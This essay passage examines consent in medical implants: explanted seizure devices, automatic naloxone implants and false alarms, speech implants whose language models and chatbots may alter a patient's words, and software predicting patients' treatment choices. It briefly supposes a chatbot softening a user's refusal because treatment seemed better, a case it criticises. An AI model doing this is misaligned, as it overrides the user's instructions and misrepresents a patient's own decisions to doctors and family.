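Rita Leggett, who took part in the trial, had had severe epilepsy since she was three. Gilbert recalls in the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* that she barely left the house before the implant. Afterwards she felt like a new person. "We were calibrated together," she says of the device in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* "We became one."

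In 2013 her neurologist told her that NeuroVista, the company that had developed the implant, had run out of money. The trial team let her keep it as long as they could before surgeons removed it. She felt that she had left part of herself behind. There seem to be few accounts of how the other participants fared after removal. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review of implant removals, mentions one patient who was confused, disoriented and anxious after losing a seizure implant.

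The Miami Herald's headline calls the removal forced. Leggett seems not to have refused the surgery outright, but she wanted to keep the device and had no practical way to do so. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) argues that the removal deprived her of abilities she had gained through the device, and asks whether this raises a human rights issue.

The loss was real, but a right to keep the hardware would not have solved her problem. The battery could have run out, a lead could have broken or the site could have become infected, with no company left to help. *The Interplay of Computing, Ethics, and Policy in Brain-Computer Interface Design* (Ugur, Pothukuchi and Bhattacharjee, 2024) notes that some trial participants whose makers went out of business offered to take on all the risk themselves, but there was still nobody to maintain or replace the devices. The paper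 suggests common standards for power supplies, sensors and software. These would make it easier for another company to take over, though standard parts may use more power than an implant can spare. Trial sponsors could also set aside money for maintenance before the first operation.

Leggett apparently had capacity throughout, so no surrogate or doctor had to decide for her. Her own decision still wasn't enough, because she depended on a company to keep the device working.

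### Stimulation before anyone can ask

The second kind of implant treats the seizure. In responsive neurostimulation, a small unit set into the skull records brain activity through electrodes and sends short bursts of current when it detects an abnormal pattern. US regulators approved NeuroPace's device in 2013 for adults with focal epilepsy, in which seizures start in one part of the brain, according to *Perioperative Management of Pediatric Epilepsy Neuromodulation Devices*. The main trial before approval was a randomised, double-blind study of 191 adults.

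*Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* summarises a more recent study of 324 patients at 32 US centres. After three years the median reduction in seizures was 82%, and 42% of patients had gone at least six months without one. The study had no comparison group, and people tend to choose surgery when their seizures are bad, so some of the improvement might have happened without the implant. NeuroPace has also run a sham-controlled trial with 100 people who have generalised epilepsy, in which seizures involve both sides of the brain from the start. Jones (2026) reports in *NeuroPace Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* that the company was still discussing that use with the FDA in August 2026.

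Nobody can consent to a burst of stimulation during a seizure. Many seizures take away awareness, and even a person who stayed aware could not consider a question and answer it in time for the device to stop the seizure. The user has to consent beforehand to the rule the device follows, as with adaptive DBS.

But the device now does more than stop seizures. *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy* explains that clinicians originally set it to stop seizures from spreading, but now generally set it to respond to abnormal activity between seizures. It therefore stimulates often, at times when the user may be perfectly able to make decisions. Clinicians can't ask the user during a seizure, but they should still ask at the next appointment. Most people with epilepsy regain capacity soon after a seizure, so they can review what the device has done and change their minds.

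### Implants that release naloxone

Opioids such as fentanyl can slow breathing until it stops. Naloxone blocks their effects and can restore breathing within minutes, but somebody has to give it, and many people overdose alone.

*An autonomous implantable device for the prevention of death from opioid overdose* (Ciatti, Vázquez-Guardado and colleagues, 2024) describes the Naloximeter, an implant that measures oxygen by shining red and infrared light into the tissue under the skin. Every ten seconds, software checks whether oxygen is low, whether it is falling, whether the light signals are changing as they would in an overdose, and whether the body has gone still. If all four conditions hold for 30 seconds, a warning appears on the user's phone. If the user seems to be asleep, the software waits 60 seconds, because sleep apnoea can also lower oxygen.

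The user then has ten seconds to respond. If they don't, an electric current splits water inside the implant into gas, and the pressure pushes naloxone through a tube into a vein. The phone alerts the emergency services at the same time. Northwestern University's *Implant Could Prevent Opioid Overdose Deaths* adds that the alert includes the user's location, but says the user has 30 seconds to cancel, not ten.

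In one test, the implant began rescuing a conscious pig 65 seconds after a large dose of fentanyl, and the pig's oxygen returned to normal within ten minutes. Without the implant's help, the same dose nearly killed a pig before the researchers intervened. Rats with a smaller version recovered in about four and a half minutes, compared with 23 minutes for rats that got no naloxone, though each group had only three or four animals. When the researchers left out the tube into the vein in pigs, naloxone reached the blood too slowly, probably because scar tissue had formed around the implant, and they had to give the drug by hand.

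A team at MIT and Brigham and Women's Hospital has built a competing implant about the size of a stick of gum. It tracks heart rate, breathing and oxygen, and releases naloxone under the skin. MIT News' *An implantable sensor could reverse opioid overdoses* (2024) reports that the device reversed overdoses in animals 96% of the time. Ciatti's failed pig experiment is a reason to check whether it still works that well after weeks in the body.

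Neither device seems to have entered human trials. In June 2026, Find Trial's *Creating a device that automatically delivers naloxone to prevent opioid overdoses* listed a related project in St Louis as early-stage research that was not enrolling patients. The MIT team said in August 2024 that it hoped to start testing in people within three to five years. According to the technology writer Sukel, the team's next step was to study the signals in patients who receive opioids during surgery.

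*A Fentanyl‐Responsive Microneedle Patch for Harm Reduction* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch, tested in mice, that doesn't rely on vital signs. It contains particles that release naloxone when fentanyl reaches them through the skin. The patch could act sooner than a device triggered by falling oxygen, but it responds to the drug whether or not the wearer is in danger. It also gives the wearer no warning and no chance to cancel, so the decision to wear it matters more.

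### Why the emergency rule is not enough

When an unconscious stranger needs immediate treatment, staff presume that the person would agree and treat them. American Nurse (2018) calls this implied consent and describes it as the only exception to the requirement for informed consent. The presumption is a reasonable guess about what most people want, but it does not apply when staff know that the patient has validly refused treatment.

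American Nurse extends the idea to a man under the influence of drugs who refuses care while his family demands it. It suggests that staff might be justified in waiting until he falls asleep and then treating him. This might save his life, but the reasoning is poor. If the drugs have taken away his capacity, his refusal doesn't bind staff even while he is awake, and if he still has capacity, his refusal stands after he falls asleep.

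The emergency rule gives weaker support for treatment by an implant than for treatment by a paramedic. A paramedic meets the patient for the first time and has moments to act. With a naloxone implant, everyone involved expects the emergency, and the doctor has weeks before implanting the device to ask what the patient wants, so there is no need to guess.

There is a good case for agreeing to rescue in advance. Ciatti and colleagues consider people leaving treatment for opioid addiction, whose risk of a fatal overdose is 10 to 16 times higher in the first months after a period of sobriety. They can think about rescue while sober, and during an overdose they will usually be unconscious, so the device would not be overriding a refusal. This makes advance agreement easier to defend here than in a self-binding directive. One person in recovery compared a rescue device to a seat belt, which you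 wear even though you don't expect to crash.

### What users worry about

*Use of a Shoulder-Mounted Wearable Sensor Prototype Designed to Detect Opioid-Related Overdose* (Roth, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 23 people who inject drugs were asked to wear a sensor on the shoulder for a week. The prototype only recorded data. In interviews afterwards, 16 of them discussed what a finished device should do, and they generally preferred one that called for help to one that injected naloxone. An earlier survey of 97 people in Philadelphia, *Willingness to use a wearable device capable of detecting and reversing overdose*, found that 76% would use a wearable device that could both detect and reverse an overdose. The two findings are compatible, since someone might accept automatic naloxone but prefer an alert. Neither study was about surgical implants.

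The main medical worry is that naloxone can cause withdrawal in someone who depends on opioids, bringing on pain, agitation and vomiting. People interviewed for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd* tended to use opioids more cautiously when naloxone was available, for fear of withdrawal. Others would take the risk, including one of Roth's participants, who said, "Being sick's my last worry."

Naloxone also doesn't reverse the animal sedatives that dealers now mix with fentanyl. An implant that detected low oxygen might release its whole supply, cause withdrawal and leave the person still barely breathing. Somebody would have to come and help them breathe, so the call for help may matter as much as the drug.

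Many users are afraid of an automatic call for an ambulance because the police may come too. Leaving out the call is dangerous, since fentanyl can outlast a dose of naloxone. The user should therefore consent to the naloxone and the call separately, and choose who gets the first alert. A friend with naloxone could have about a minute to respond before the phone called an ambulance. Roth's participants wanted this kind of choice, and some were happy for the device to call emergency services immediately.

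### Alarm first, then action

Both the Naloximeter and the MIT device give the user a chance to object before they act. The MIT device buzzes and sends an alert that lets the user override the release of naloxone, according to Scimex's *Implantable device detects opioid overdose and automatically administers naloxone in animal trials*.

Some insulin pumps have used a similar arrangement for years. Too much insulin can lower a person's blood sugar until they pass out, often at night. A sensor under the skin tracks glucose, and the pump sounds an alarm and suspends insulin when glucose falls to a preset level. A wearer who is awake and well can start the insulin again. If nobody responds, the insulin stays off, though a typical early model restarted it after two hours.

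If the pump suspends insulin by mistake, the wearer usually has somewhat high blood sugar for a while and can undo the suspension by pressing a button. An injection of naloxone can't be undone, so there is more reason for a naloxone implant to wait for an answer before acting. But it also has less time to wait, because low oxygen can injure the brain within minutes.

Silence is also hard to interpret. A person who doesn't answer within ten seconds may be dying, or may be in the shower or away from the phone. A sleeping user with apnoea is more likely to trigger a false alarm and less likely to cancel it. A loud buzz from the implant itself would help, as would a longer wait when oxygen is falling slowly.

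### One overdose and seven false alarms

Suppose a user has one overdose in two years (730 days), and the implant detects 95% of overdoses. It has a small chance of giving a false alarm on each of the other days. The figures are invented, and the table assumes that nobody cancels an alarm.

| Over two years | False-alarm rate of 0.1% a day | False-alarm rate of 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Real overdoses detected | 0.95 | 0.95 |
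| Needless activations | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| Share of activations that are real | 57% | 12% |
| Chance of at least one needless activation | 52% | More than 99% |

Over two years with one overdose, there are 729 other days on which a false alarm can happen. A false-alarm rate of 1% a day would cause about seven needless activations, so about seven out of eight activations would be mistakes. If the user cancelled nine out of ten false alarms in time, the needless activations would fall to about 0.7, or to about 0.07 if the false-alarm rate were 0.1% a day.

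Seven needless injections might still be worth it to someone who would otherwise die alone, but the harm they do would vary greatly between users. Naloxone does little to a person with no opioids in their body, so a false alarm might mean only a sore arm and an embarrassing visit from an ambulance crew. Someone who takes methadone could go into withdrawal each time. A false alarm could also empty the implant, leaving the user unprotected until somebody refilled or replaced it.

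A doctor who tells a patient that the device catches 95% of overdoses should also explain how many needless activations to expect and what each would do to them. The doctor should ask for consent again if the patient starts methadone or relapses. By contrast, it is acceptable for a responsive neurostimulator to respond to a lot of harmless brain activity, because an unnecessary burst of stimulation does its user very little harm.

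No one yet knows the false-alarm rate in real patients. Ciatti and colleagues checked for false alarms in three healthy pigs, and the pig they describe most fully went 24 hours without one. Even if all three had done so, that would be weak evidence of a low rate, because a device that gave a false alarm once a week would still give none in three days about 63% of the time. The first human users should be able to choose an alert-only setting until researchers have measured the rate in people's daily lives.

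### Pressure to accept, and people who do not want rescue

An implant could help most in the months after treatment, when people are also least free to refuse one. A clinic might require it for discharge, a judge might require it for release, or parents might refuse to have their son home without it.

Courts already put similar pressure on people to accept addiction drugs. *Medication assisted treatment (MAT) in criminal justice settings as a double-edged sword* argues that a judge should neither order nor offer long-acting treatment as a condition of supervision or release, because defendants may be unable to choose freely. By contrast, D'Hotman, Pugh and Douglas (2018) argue in *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?* that giving methadone to someone who accepted it to avoid prison is typically permissible, even if the pressure made the consent invalid, because the treatment greatly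 benefits both the offender and society.

The argument about methadone does not transfer easily to a naloxone implant. Methadone treats the addiction, whereas the implant only interrupts an overdose, so the implant would do little to reduce crime. The implant also requires surgery, monitors the body all day and can report the user's location. A court could offer it to everyone on the same terms and let them refuse without penalty. Families will put pressure on people whatever the law says, so the doctor should see the patient alone and make clear that the patient can have the device switched off later.

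If someone with capacity does not want to be rescued, the doctor should not implant the device, or should switch it off if it is already implanted, as with a defibrillator. A sudden request from someone in despair needs an urgent assessment first, because they may lack capacity or may feel differently within days.

The right response is harder to determine when a user presses cancel after an overdose alarm, because the button press doesn't show whether they are awake and annoyed by a false alarm, too short of oxygen to understand the question, or trying to die. Cancelling could stop the injection only briefly, with a second alarm if the user's oxygen keeps falling. Users could agree to this in advance, or insist that cancelling always prevent the injection entirely.

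After a rescue, the user may wake up and tell the ambulance crew to leave. *From Opioid Overdose to LVAD Refusals* (Smith, Smolenski and colleagues, 2024) discusses the argument that such patients can seem to meet the usual criteria for capacity without refusing autonomously. Withdrawal and fear of arrest could both distort the decision, but a patient who refuses may also be competent and simply dislike hospitals. The crew should assess what this patient understands, including whether they know that the naloxone may wear off before the fentanyl does.

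Ugur and colleagues imagine a more capable implant that detects a serious condition it was not designed to treat, and could save the user's life by reporting it to a doctor. The emergency presumption is easier to justify here because nobody had a chance to ask the user about that condition. It supports alerting the user, and then a doctor if the user doesn't respond. It gives much less support to starting a treatment the user has never discussed, particularly when a person could reach them in time.

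## Speech implants that use language models

Someone with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, may know exactly what they want to say but be unable to speak or press a button. A speech implant can put their message into words, usually with help from a language model, software that has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to go together. Doctors and relatives who act on those words need to know how many of them came from the patient.

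### From brain signal to sentence

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS, known as T15, who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. When he tries to speak, 256 electrodes record activity in the part of his brain that controls the speech muscles. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which of 39 English speech sounds he is attempting. A simple language model turns the sounds into possible word sequences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and a larger one picks the most plausible sentence. T15 can correct the sentence by looking at buttons on a screen, rate its accuracy, and have the computer read it aloud in a voice modelled on the one he had before ALS.

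| Step | How the output can stop being the user's |
|---|---|
| Detecting an attempt to speak | The software responds to a private thought or to someone else's voice |
| Identifying the sounds | It mistakes one sound for another |
| Choosing the words | The language model replaces an unusual sentence with a more common one |
| Completing or proposing a sentence | The user accepts something they would not have thought of saying |
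| Confirming the sentence | The user approves an error by accident or is too tired to fix it |
| Speaking it aloud | Listeners hear the user's voice and assume that the user chose every word |

T15's implant does everything in the table except propose sentences. When the researchers gave him sentences to repeat, the newest version got 0.8% of the words wrong. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026) reports that an earlier implant with a vocabulary of the same size got 23.8% wrong. At home, T15 averaged 56 words a minute with his implant, compared with six or seven when he used a head-controlled mouse or an expert interpreter.

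T15's everyday results were less accurate. Of 183,060 sentences, he rated 53.3% completely correct and corrected another 12.9% himself. He rated a further 26.1% mostly correct, meaning that about two-thirds or more of the words were right. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so at 99.2% accuracy more than nine in ten should have been perfect. The gap is partly because the home figures include results from older versions of the software, and because he had switched to mouthing words silently, which tired him less but was harder to decode. He was also saying whatever he liked instead of repeating a prompt.

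This was good enough for him to keep a full-time job. But the mistakes are hard to spot because the language model produces fluent sentences even when it is wrong. One sentence that T15 marked as mostly correct read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A listener might guess that the whales were a mistake, but a doctor who read "I want to stop the treatment" would have no reason to suspect that the patient had said "start".

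*Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (Sankaran, Moses and colleagues, 2023) compares this use of a language model to autocorrect. It argues that the model usually brings the output closer to what the user meant, because decoding without it is so error-prone. That is probably right on average, but the model favours what people commonly say, so it may help least when a patient wants to say something unusual, such as refusing a treatment that most people accept.

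### Words the user did not mean to say

An implant can also produce words when the user is not trying to speak. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in four people with implants, imagining a word produced a weaker version of the brain activity involved in trying to say it. The researchers decoded imagined sentences from two of the participants using a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and got 26% to 54% of the words wrong. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also picked up imagined speech more often than chance.

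Those participants had been asked to imagine sentences. In another test, two people counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder detected rising numbers although nobody had told them to count in words. When participants thought about a topic, the output was mostly gibberish. Current implants therefore can't read a train of thought, but they might pick up a stray word such as "yes".

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder to treat imagined speech as silence, which worked on recorded data but still needs testing in live use. They also had one participant unlock the system by imagining a keyword, which it recognised with 98.75% accuracy. A keyword protects private thoughts well but does little for consent, because the system can still get the next word wrong once it is unlocked.

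Other people's voices can cause false output too. In *Don't put words in my mouth*, Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) studied five people who had temporary electrodes before epilepsy surgery. A decoder trained on syllables the participants had spoken could also respond when they only watched and listened to someone else. The researchers could train software to tell speaking from listening, and *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a newer voice implant that stayed silent during surrounding conversations. The problem looks solvable, but designers should test for it in medical consultations, where someone else does much of the talking.

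*Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (Sankaran and Chiong, 2026) proposes judging speech implants by whether the signals they decode carry "communicative intent", meaning the user was trying to tell somebody something. Activity in the brain areas that control the speech muscles is fairly good evidence of this intent. Activity in the wider network that represents meaning is weaker evidence, because it also occurs when a person watches a film or thinks privately.

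Some people with ALS lose cells in the brain areas that control speech muscles and may need an implant that decodes meaning instead. Such an implant captures the gist of a thought but not its exact wording, and the gist may not be enough for a medical decision. "I don't want a ventilator" and "I don't want a ventilator yet" have much the same gist, but a doctor should respond to them very differently.

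### Whose words they are

Nancy Smith was a pianist until a car crash in 2008 paralysed her from the neck down. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025) reports that she later joined a trial of implants in two areas of the brain, one of them involved in planning. The implants let her play simple tunes, such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", by imagining that she was playing an on-screen keyboard. She said it felt as if "the keys just automatically hit themselves". According to Richard Andersen, who led the trial, the system detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to play.

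She had meant to play the tune, so the music could still have been hers even though she felt that the piano played itself. Someone could also feel that a sentence was their own when a chatbot had written it. But if a device acts before the user is aware of trying, the user has no chance to change their mind. That hardly matters for a nursery rhyme, but a patient agreeing to surgery should have time to stop the "yes" before anyone hears it.

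Synchron, which makes an implant for selecting options on a screen, has found a brain signal that appears just before a user picks the wrong option. The software could use this signal to correct the mistake automatically. This would be convenient when ordering a film, but if a patient chose "no" on a consent form and the software treated that as a slip, it would overrule a refusal.

Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI* (2025) quotes him explaining that the implant reads only how he wants to move. Signals related to his tongue move a cursor, and he clicks by trying to clench his jaw. To keep up with conversations, he uses an app that listens to the people around him and offers replies written by the chatbot Grok. For example, when a friend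 needed a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, the app suggested a bouquet of carrots. The app can speak the replies in a clone of his old voice.

People on the social network X noticed how polished his written answers were, and he confirmed that Grok had helped. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he told a journalist. Grok works from what he types and what the app hears, so it could offer the same replies to someone using an ordinary keyboard. The ethicist Nita Farahany recounts his use of Grok in an article for CAFE, which overstates what the implant does by describing Grok as turning his thoughts into sentences.

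Smith seems right to call the answers his own. He reads them, chooses one and accepts responsibility for it, much as a politician does with a speechwriter's draft. Farahany warns that dismissing his words as not really his would take away the voice he has worked to regain. But a politician can easily rewrite a draft, whereas Smith has to type any changes with a cursor while the conversation moves on, so he has a strong reason to accept a reply that is nearly right. That is fine for a joke about carrots, but Farahany points out that when he expresses a medical preference, the chatbot might add a detail he never intended.

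Sankaran and colleagues compare this kind of help to autocomplete and distinguish it from autocorrect. They want users to be able to trade speed for accuracy depending on the situation. Smith would like a model trained on his own past writing. Its suggestions would probably need less editing, but its mistakes would sound more like him, so his family would find them harder to notice.

Farahany would give companies a legal duty to act in their users' best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. That duty would help against a company that used a patient's conversations to sell advertising. But a lawyer also has to follow a competent client's instructions. A chatbot that softened a user's refusal because treatment seemed better for them would wrongly put their supposed best interests ahead of their instructions.

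### Checking that a yes is the patient's

Suppose a patient named Maya has ALS, an implant like T15's and a chatbot like Bradford Smith's. She can still make her own decisions. Her breathing is failing, and her doctor asks whether she wants a ventilator connected through a tube in her windpipe. Her computer produces the reply, "Yes, I want to keep fighting for my family."

The doctor can't tell whether Maya composed this or picked it from a list because it was close enough. The first step is to turn off the suggestions and stop the app from listening. The doctor can then ask Maya to explain what the ventilator would do and what worries her about it, spelling out words if necessary. Her explanation is better evidence than a "yes", because a decoding error is unlikely to produce a relevant explanation.

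Asking the same question several times guards against random errors. If the decoder confused "yes" and "no" 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get the answer wrong all three times in only one of every 8,000 sets of three. But repetition doesn't correct a bias towards "yes", because the same bias affects every answer.

The doctor can catch this problem by asking "Do you want the ventilator?" and later "Would you rather go without it?" If both answers are "yes", something is wrong. This works only while the suggestions are off, because a chatbot with access to both questions could supply consistent answers that Maya had not chosen.

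Maya should then confirm the final sentence without using the speech decoder. Sankaran and colleagues recommend a separate, highly reliable signal for endorsing messages when the stakes are high, such as eye gaze or an attempted hand movement. If the speech decoder handled both the answer and the confirmation, one fault could affect both. However, eye tracking may stop working over time. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* (2025) describes a patient who used an implant for seven years and came to depend on it entirely as eye tracking failed. For such a patient, an attempted hand movement may be the only independent check left.

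Finally, Maya needs a way to take back her "yes" until the operation starts, and a day to think if her breathing allows it. A single "no" should halt the plan until the doctor has checked whether she meant it. It should not be final on its own, because a false "no" could deprive Maya of a treatment she wants.

Doctors do not ask this much of patients who can talk. The extra checks are fair only because the device makes mistakes, not because anyone doubts Maya's mental capacity, and doctors should drop them as the error rate falls. Too many questions could also feel like pressure to change her answer. Card and colleagues found that fatigue affected T15's accuracy, so a long session could also make the answers less reliable.

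### When a patient can decide only in part

Some people regain a way to communicate before they regain the full capacity to decide. Joseph Fins, a physician and ethicist, writes about people in a minimally conscious state, who show awareness only intermittently after a severe brain injury. A few have begun to answer questions with the help of drugs, brain stimulation or a simple eye-tracking device. The law would usually leave their decisions entirely to a surrogate.

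Fins (2018), in *Mosaic Decisionmaking and Reemergent Agency after Severe Brain Injury*, proposes that four people decide together: the patient, the surrogate, a medical professional, and an advocate who has survived a brain injury or cared for someone with one. They would consider the patient's earlier wishes, medical best interests and present views. The patient's assent or dissent would count, though it would be weaker than legal consent or refusal. The surrogate would take the lead and could veto any decision unless a court ordered otherwise, but could not normally decide alone.

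One of his examples is Kenny Quigley, who lived in a group home after a brain injury. His mother and wife leaned toward moving him somewhere with better medical care. His mother asked him on different days whether he was happy there and whether he wanted to leave. He consistently said he was happy and did not want to go, and he moved around the home as though he belonged there. The family changed their minds and let him stay.

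Fins warns that silence is much harder to interpret than an answer. In a brain-scanning study, researchers first thought that a young woman called Maggie Worthen had not responded, then found that her answers came so slowly that they overlapped with the next question. Silence may also mean that a patient is drowsy, is choosing not to reply, or has faulty equipment. Even clear answers depend on what people ask. Maggie's mother, Nancy, worried that "the only questions that she can answer are the ones I choose".

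A speech implant would help with Nancy Worthen's worry if it let a patient raise a subject herself. A chatbot that wrote the patient's side of the conversation would recreate the problem, because the software would choose the subject.

Fins admits that he has no good procedure for choosing the advocate, and fears that the doctor and advocate could side together against a well-meaning surrogate. He offers the proposal as a guide to thinking, not a set of rules. The surrogate's veto is another weakness when the device is already running. If the patient kept asking for it to be turned down and the surrogate vetoed the change, the device would continue unchanged. As with Helen's distress, the patient's dissent should be enough for a safe, reversible pause.

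The proposal would be wrong for T15, Bradford Smith or Maya as she is now. They can decide for themselves, and a surrogate with a veto would take away a right they still have. The proposal becomes relevant to Maya only if her mind begins to fail.

### When fluent text hides cognitive decline

*Update on recent advances in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2024) reports that up to half of people with ALS have changes in thinking or behaviour, and that 5% to 15% have frontotemporal dementia, which damages judgement, behaviour and language. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* (2025) reports that up to 80% have some impairment by the end stage, and argues that some end-stage patients who appear to be completely locked in have in fact lost normal consciousness.

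If Maya could speak, her family might notice her starting to lose words or miss the point of a conversation. The language model could hide both changes by repairing her grammar while the chatbot suggested sensible replies to her visitors. She might only need to click on the first suggestion.

Her doctors therefore need a baseline from early in the disease. In *Early cognitive decline in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and its relation to driving*, Taule, Tysnes and colleagues (2025) tested patients within four months of diagnosis and again four months later. A similar schedule would suit people due to receive a speech implant. The tests should cover planning, language and the understanding of other people, all of which ALS can affect. Maya should take them with the suggestions off, which would only slow her writing for an hour, whereas the Dutch man with Parkinson's had to lose his mobility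 each time his doctors checked what he wanted.

Records from the software could show when to test her again. Warning signs would include accepting nearly every suggestion unchanged, no longer starting new subjects, and no longer correcting obvious mistakes. With her prior agreement, the app could occasionally offer a reply she would normally reject, such as a request for sugar in her tea when she has never taken it. None of these signs would prove she lacked capacity. She might be tired or depressed, or her eyes might be getting weaker, so the signs should lead to an assessment by a person.

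The decoder's learning could make the decline harder to detect. T15's decoder trains on sentences he has confirmed as correct. If Maya began to confirm every sentence, her decoder would train on its own mistakes, and her ratings would still look excellent.

Once there is serious doubt about a user's capacity to make decisions, the implant's chatbot should stop proposing sentences about medical treatment, money or the implant itself. The software should learn from the user's ratings only if someone checks them, and should speak its own suggestions in the user's voice only if it tells listeners where they came from. The user could have these functions back if an assessment showed that they still had capacity, or if they regained it.

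She should keep the basic decoder, including its autocorrect, since her words might be unreadable without it. Even if she could no longer weigh the risks of a ventilator, she might still know which of her sisters she wants to see. Her family could also keep the suggested jokes if she enjoys them and everyone knows that the language model wrote them.

*Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS* (2026) reports a German survey in which 48% of directives named loss of communication as a condition for stopping life-prolonging treatment. If Maya's directive included this condition and the chatbot kept talking to visitors after she no longer understood them, her family might believe the condition had not been met and keep her on a ventilator she had meant to refuse. Her directive should say that only answers given with the suggestions off count as communication.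 It should also say how long to wait if the implant breaks, so that nobody mistakes a technical fault for a loss of mental capacity.

Maya should be able to turn off the chatbot's suggestions even after she has lost the capacity to make larger decisions. Neuralink's engineers worked with Bradford Smith on a "parking spot" where he can leave the cursor while he watches a video or takes a nap. Maya's command could be equally simple, and the software should carry it out without asking her for a reason, because a few hours without suggestions would do her little harm.

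## Software that predicts what a patient would choose

If Maya lost the capacity to decide, switching off the chatbot's suggestions would stop visitors from mistaking them for her wishes, but her surrogate would still have to work out what she would have wanted. Software trained on her past choices and messages might help. Researchers have proposed building it mainly because relatives often guess a patient's wishes wrong.

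### How often relatives guess right

Researchers can't check a surrogate's guess with an unconscious patient, so they test surrogates on people who can still answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes the usual method. A patient imagines a situation, such as being in a coma after a stroke and needing a machine to breathe, and says whether they would want a treatment. The surrogate separately predicts the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

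Surrogates whom the patients had chosen predicted their preferences no more accurately than next of kin did, and discussing those preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy. The second finding is less certain. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review of studies about cognitive impairment, includes a small 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed preferences were considerably more accurate. The median accuracy across the studies in that review was 71%.

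These percentages can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. A study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked about treatments for stroke. Surrogates were 96% accurate on whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, but only because almost everyone wanted it. They identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug, and two of the 19 who wanted a procedure to remove the clot. A surrogate who always gave the more popular answer would have scored slightly higher on both questions.

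Partners also tend to be overconfident. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland gave about their partners with the partners' own answers. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well, but 27% were wrong about whether their partner would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and others did not know.

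### Predicting from similar people, or from the patient's own past

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains, researchers would first survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experience of illness, and ask what they would choose in various medical scenarios. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. Doctors could then enter an incapacitated patient's details and get the probability that someone like her would want a particular treatment.

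*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The original predictor might show that most young women like her would refuse it, but S might have disagreed with them.

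The proposed alternative, the personalised predictor, starts with a language model and trains it further on material by or about one person. That could include emails, social media posts, health records and recorded conversations with doctors. While she still had capacity, the patient could also answer questions about treatment or play a game in which she traded one outcome against another. Relatives could add what they knew. Developers could give medical answers more influence than shopping history by repeating those answers more often in training. The model would then predict which treatment she would choose, how strongly she would prefer it, and how much she would want her family involved.

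Earp and colleagues want patients to decide in advance whether to have a predictor and which data it may use. Relatives with legal authority would decide how to use its forecast. The software could run on a local computer, so private messages would not have to go to a technology company. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) describes a race to build ever more personalised predictors, in the belief that more detailed data and AI methods will bring forecasts closer to what patients really want.

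### How well the predictors work

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) carried out the first real test of the idea, using data on 1,811 people from the same Swiss survey. They built three models to predict whether someone would want CPR. One used demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably have in its records, and a personalised one included people's values. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners.

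The margin is less impressive than it sounds. Among the people Meier and colleagues studied, 63% wanted CPR, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right about 63% of the time. The comparison with partners may also be unfair. Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode about the study, puts the partners' accuracy at about 58% and mentions that many answered "don't know". If 58% were right and 27% wrong, the partners who gave an answer were right about 68% of the time. A partner who says "don't know" also does less harm than a program that always answers.

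The podcast's hosts, an AI researcher and an emergency doctor, were struck that demographic details such as age and sex influenced the predictions more than personal values did. This gives little support to the hope that such software would capture a patient's own reasons.

Tests of language models have produced mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict 20 of a patient's choices between cancer treatments after showing it 28 others. It was right about 70% of the time. In a later test on donor kidney offers, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), it reached 80% after seeing only five of a patient's choices. But both tests used synthetic patients, whose choices the researchers had generated from real patients' data. Real people are probably less consistent.

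*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a test of whether language models could predict individual people's views on who should receive a transplant. Showing the models 20 of a person's earlier decisions barely helped. A small neural network trained on the same 20 reached 82% accuracy, so the decisions contained useful information that the language models did not use. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may do better, so all these tests are worth repeating.

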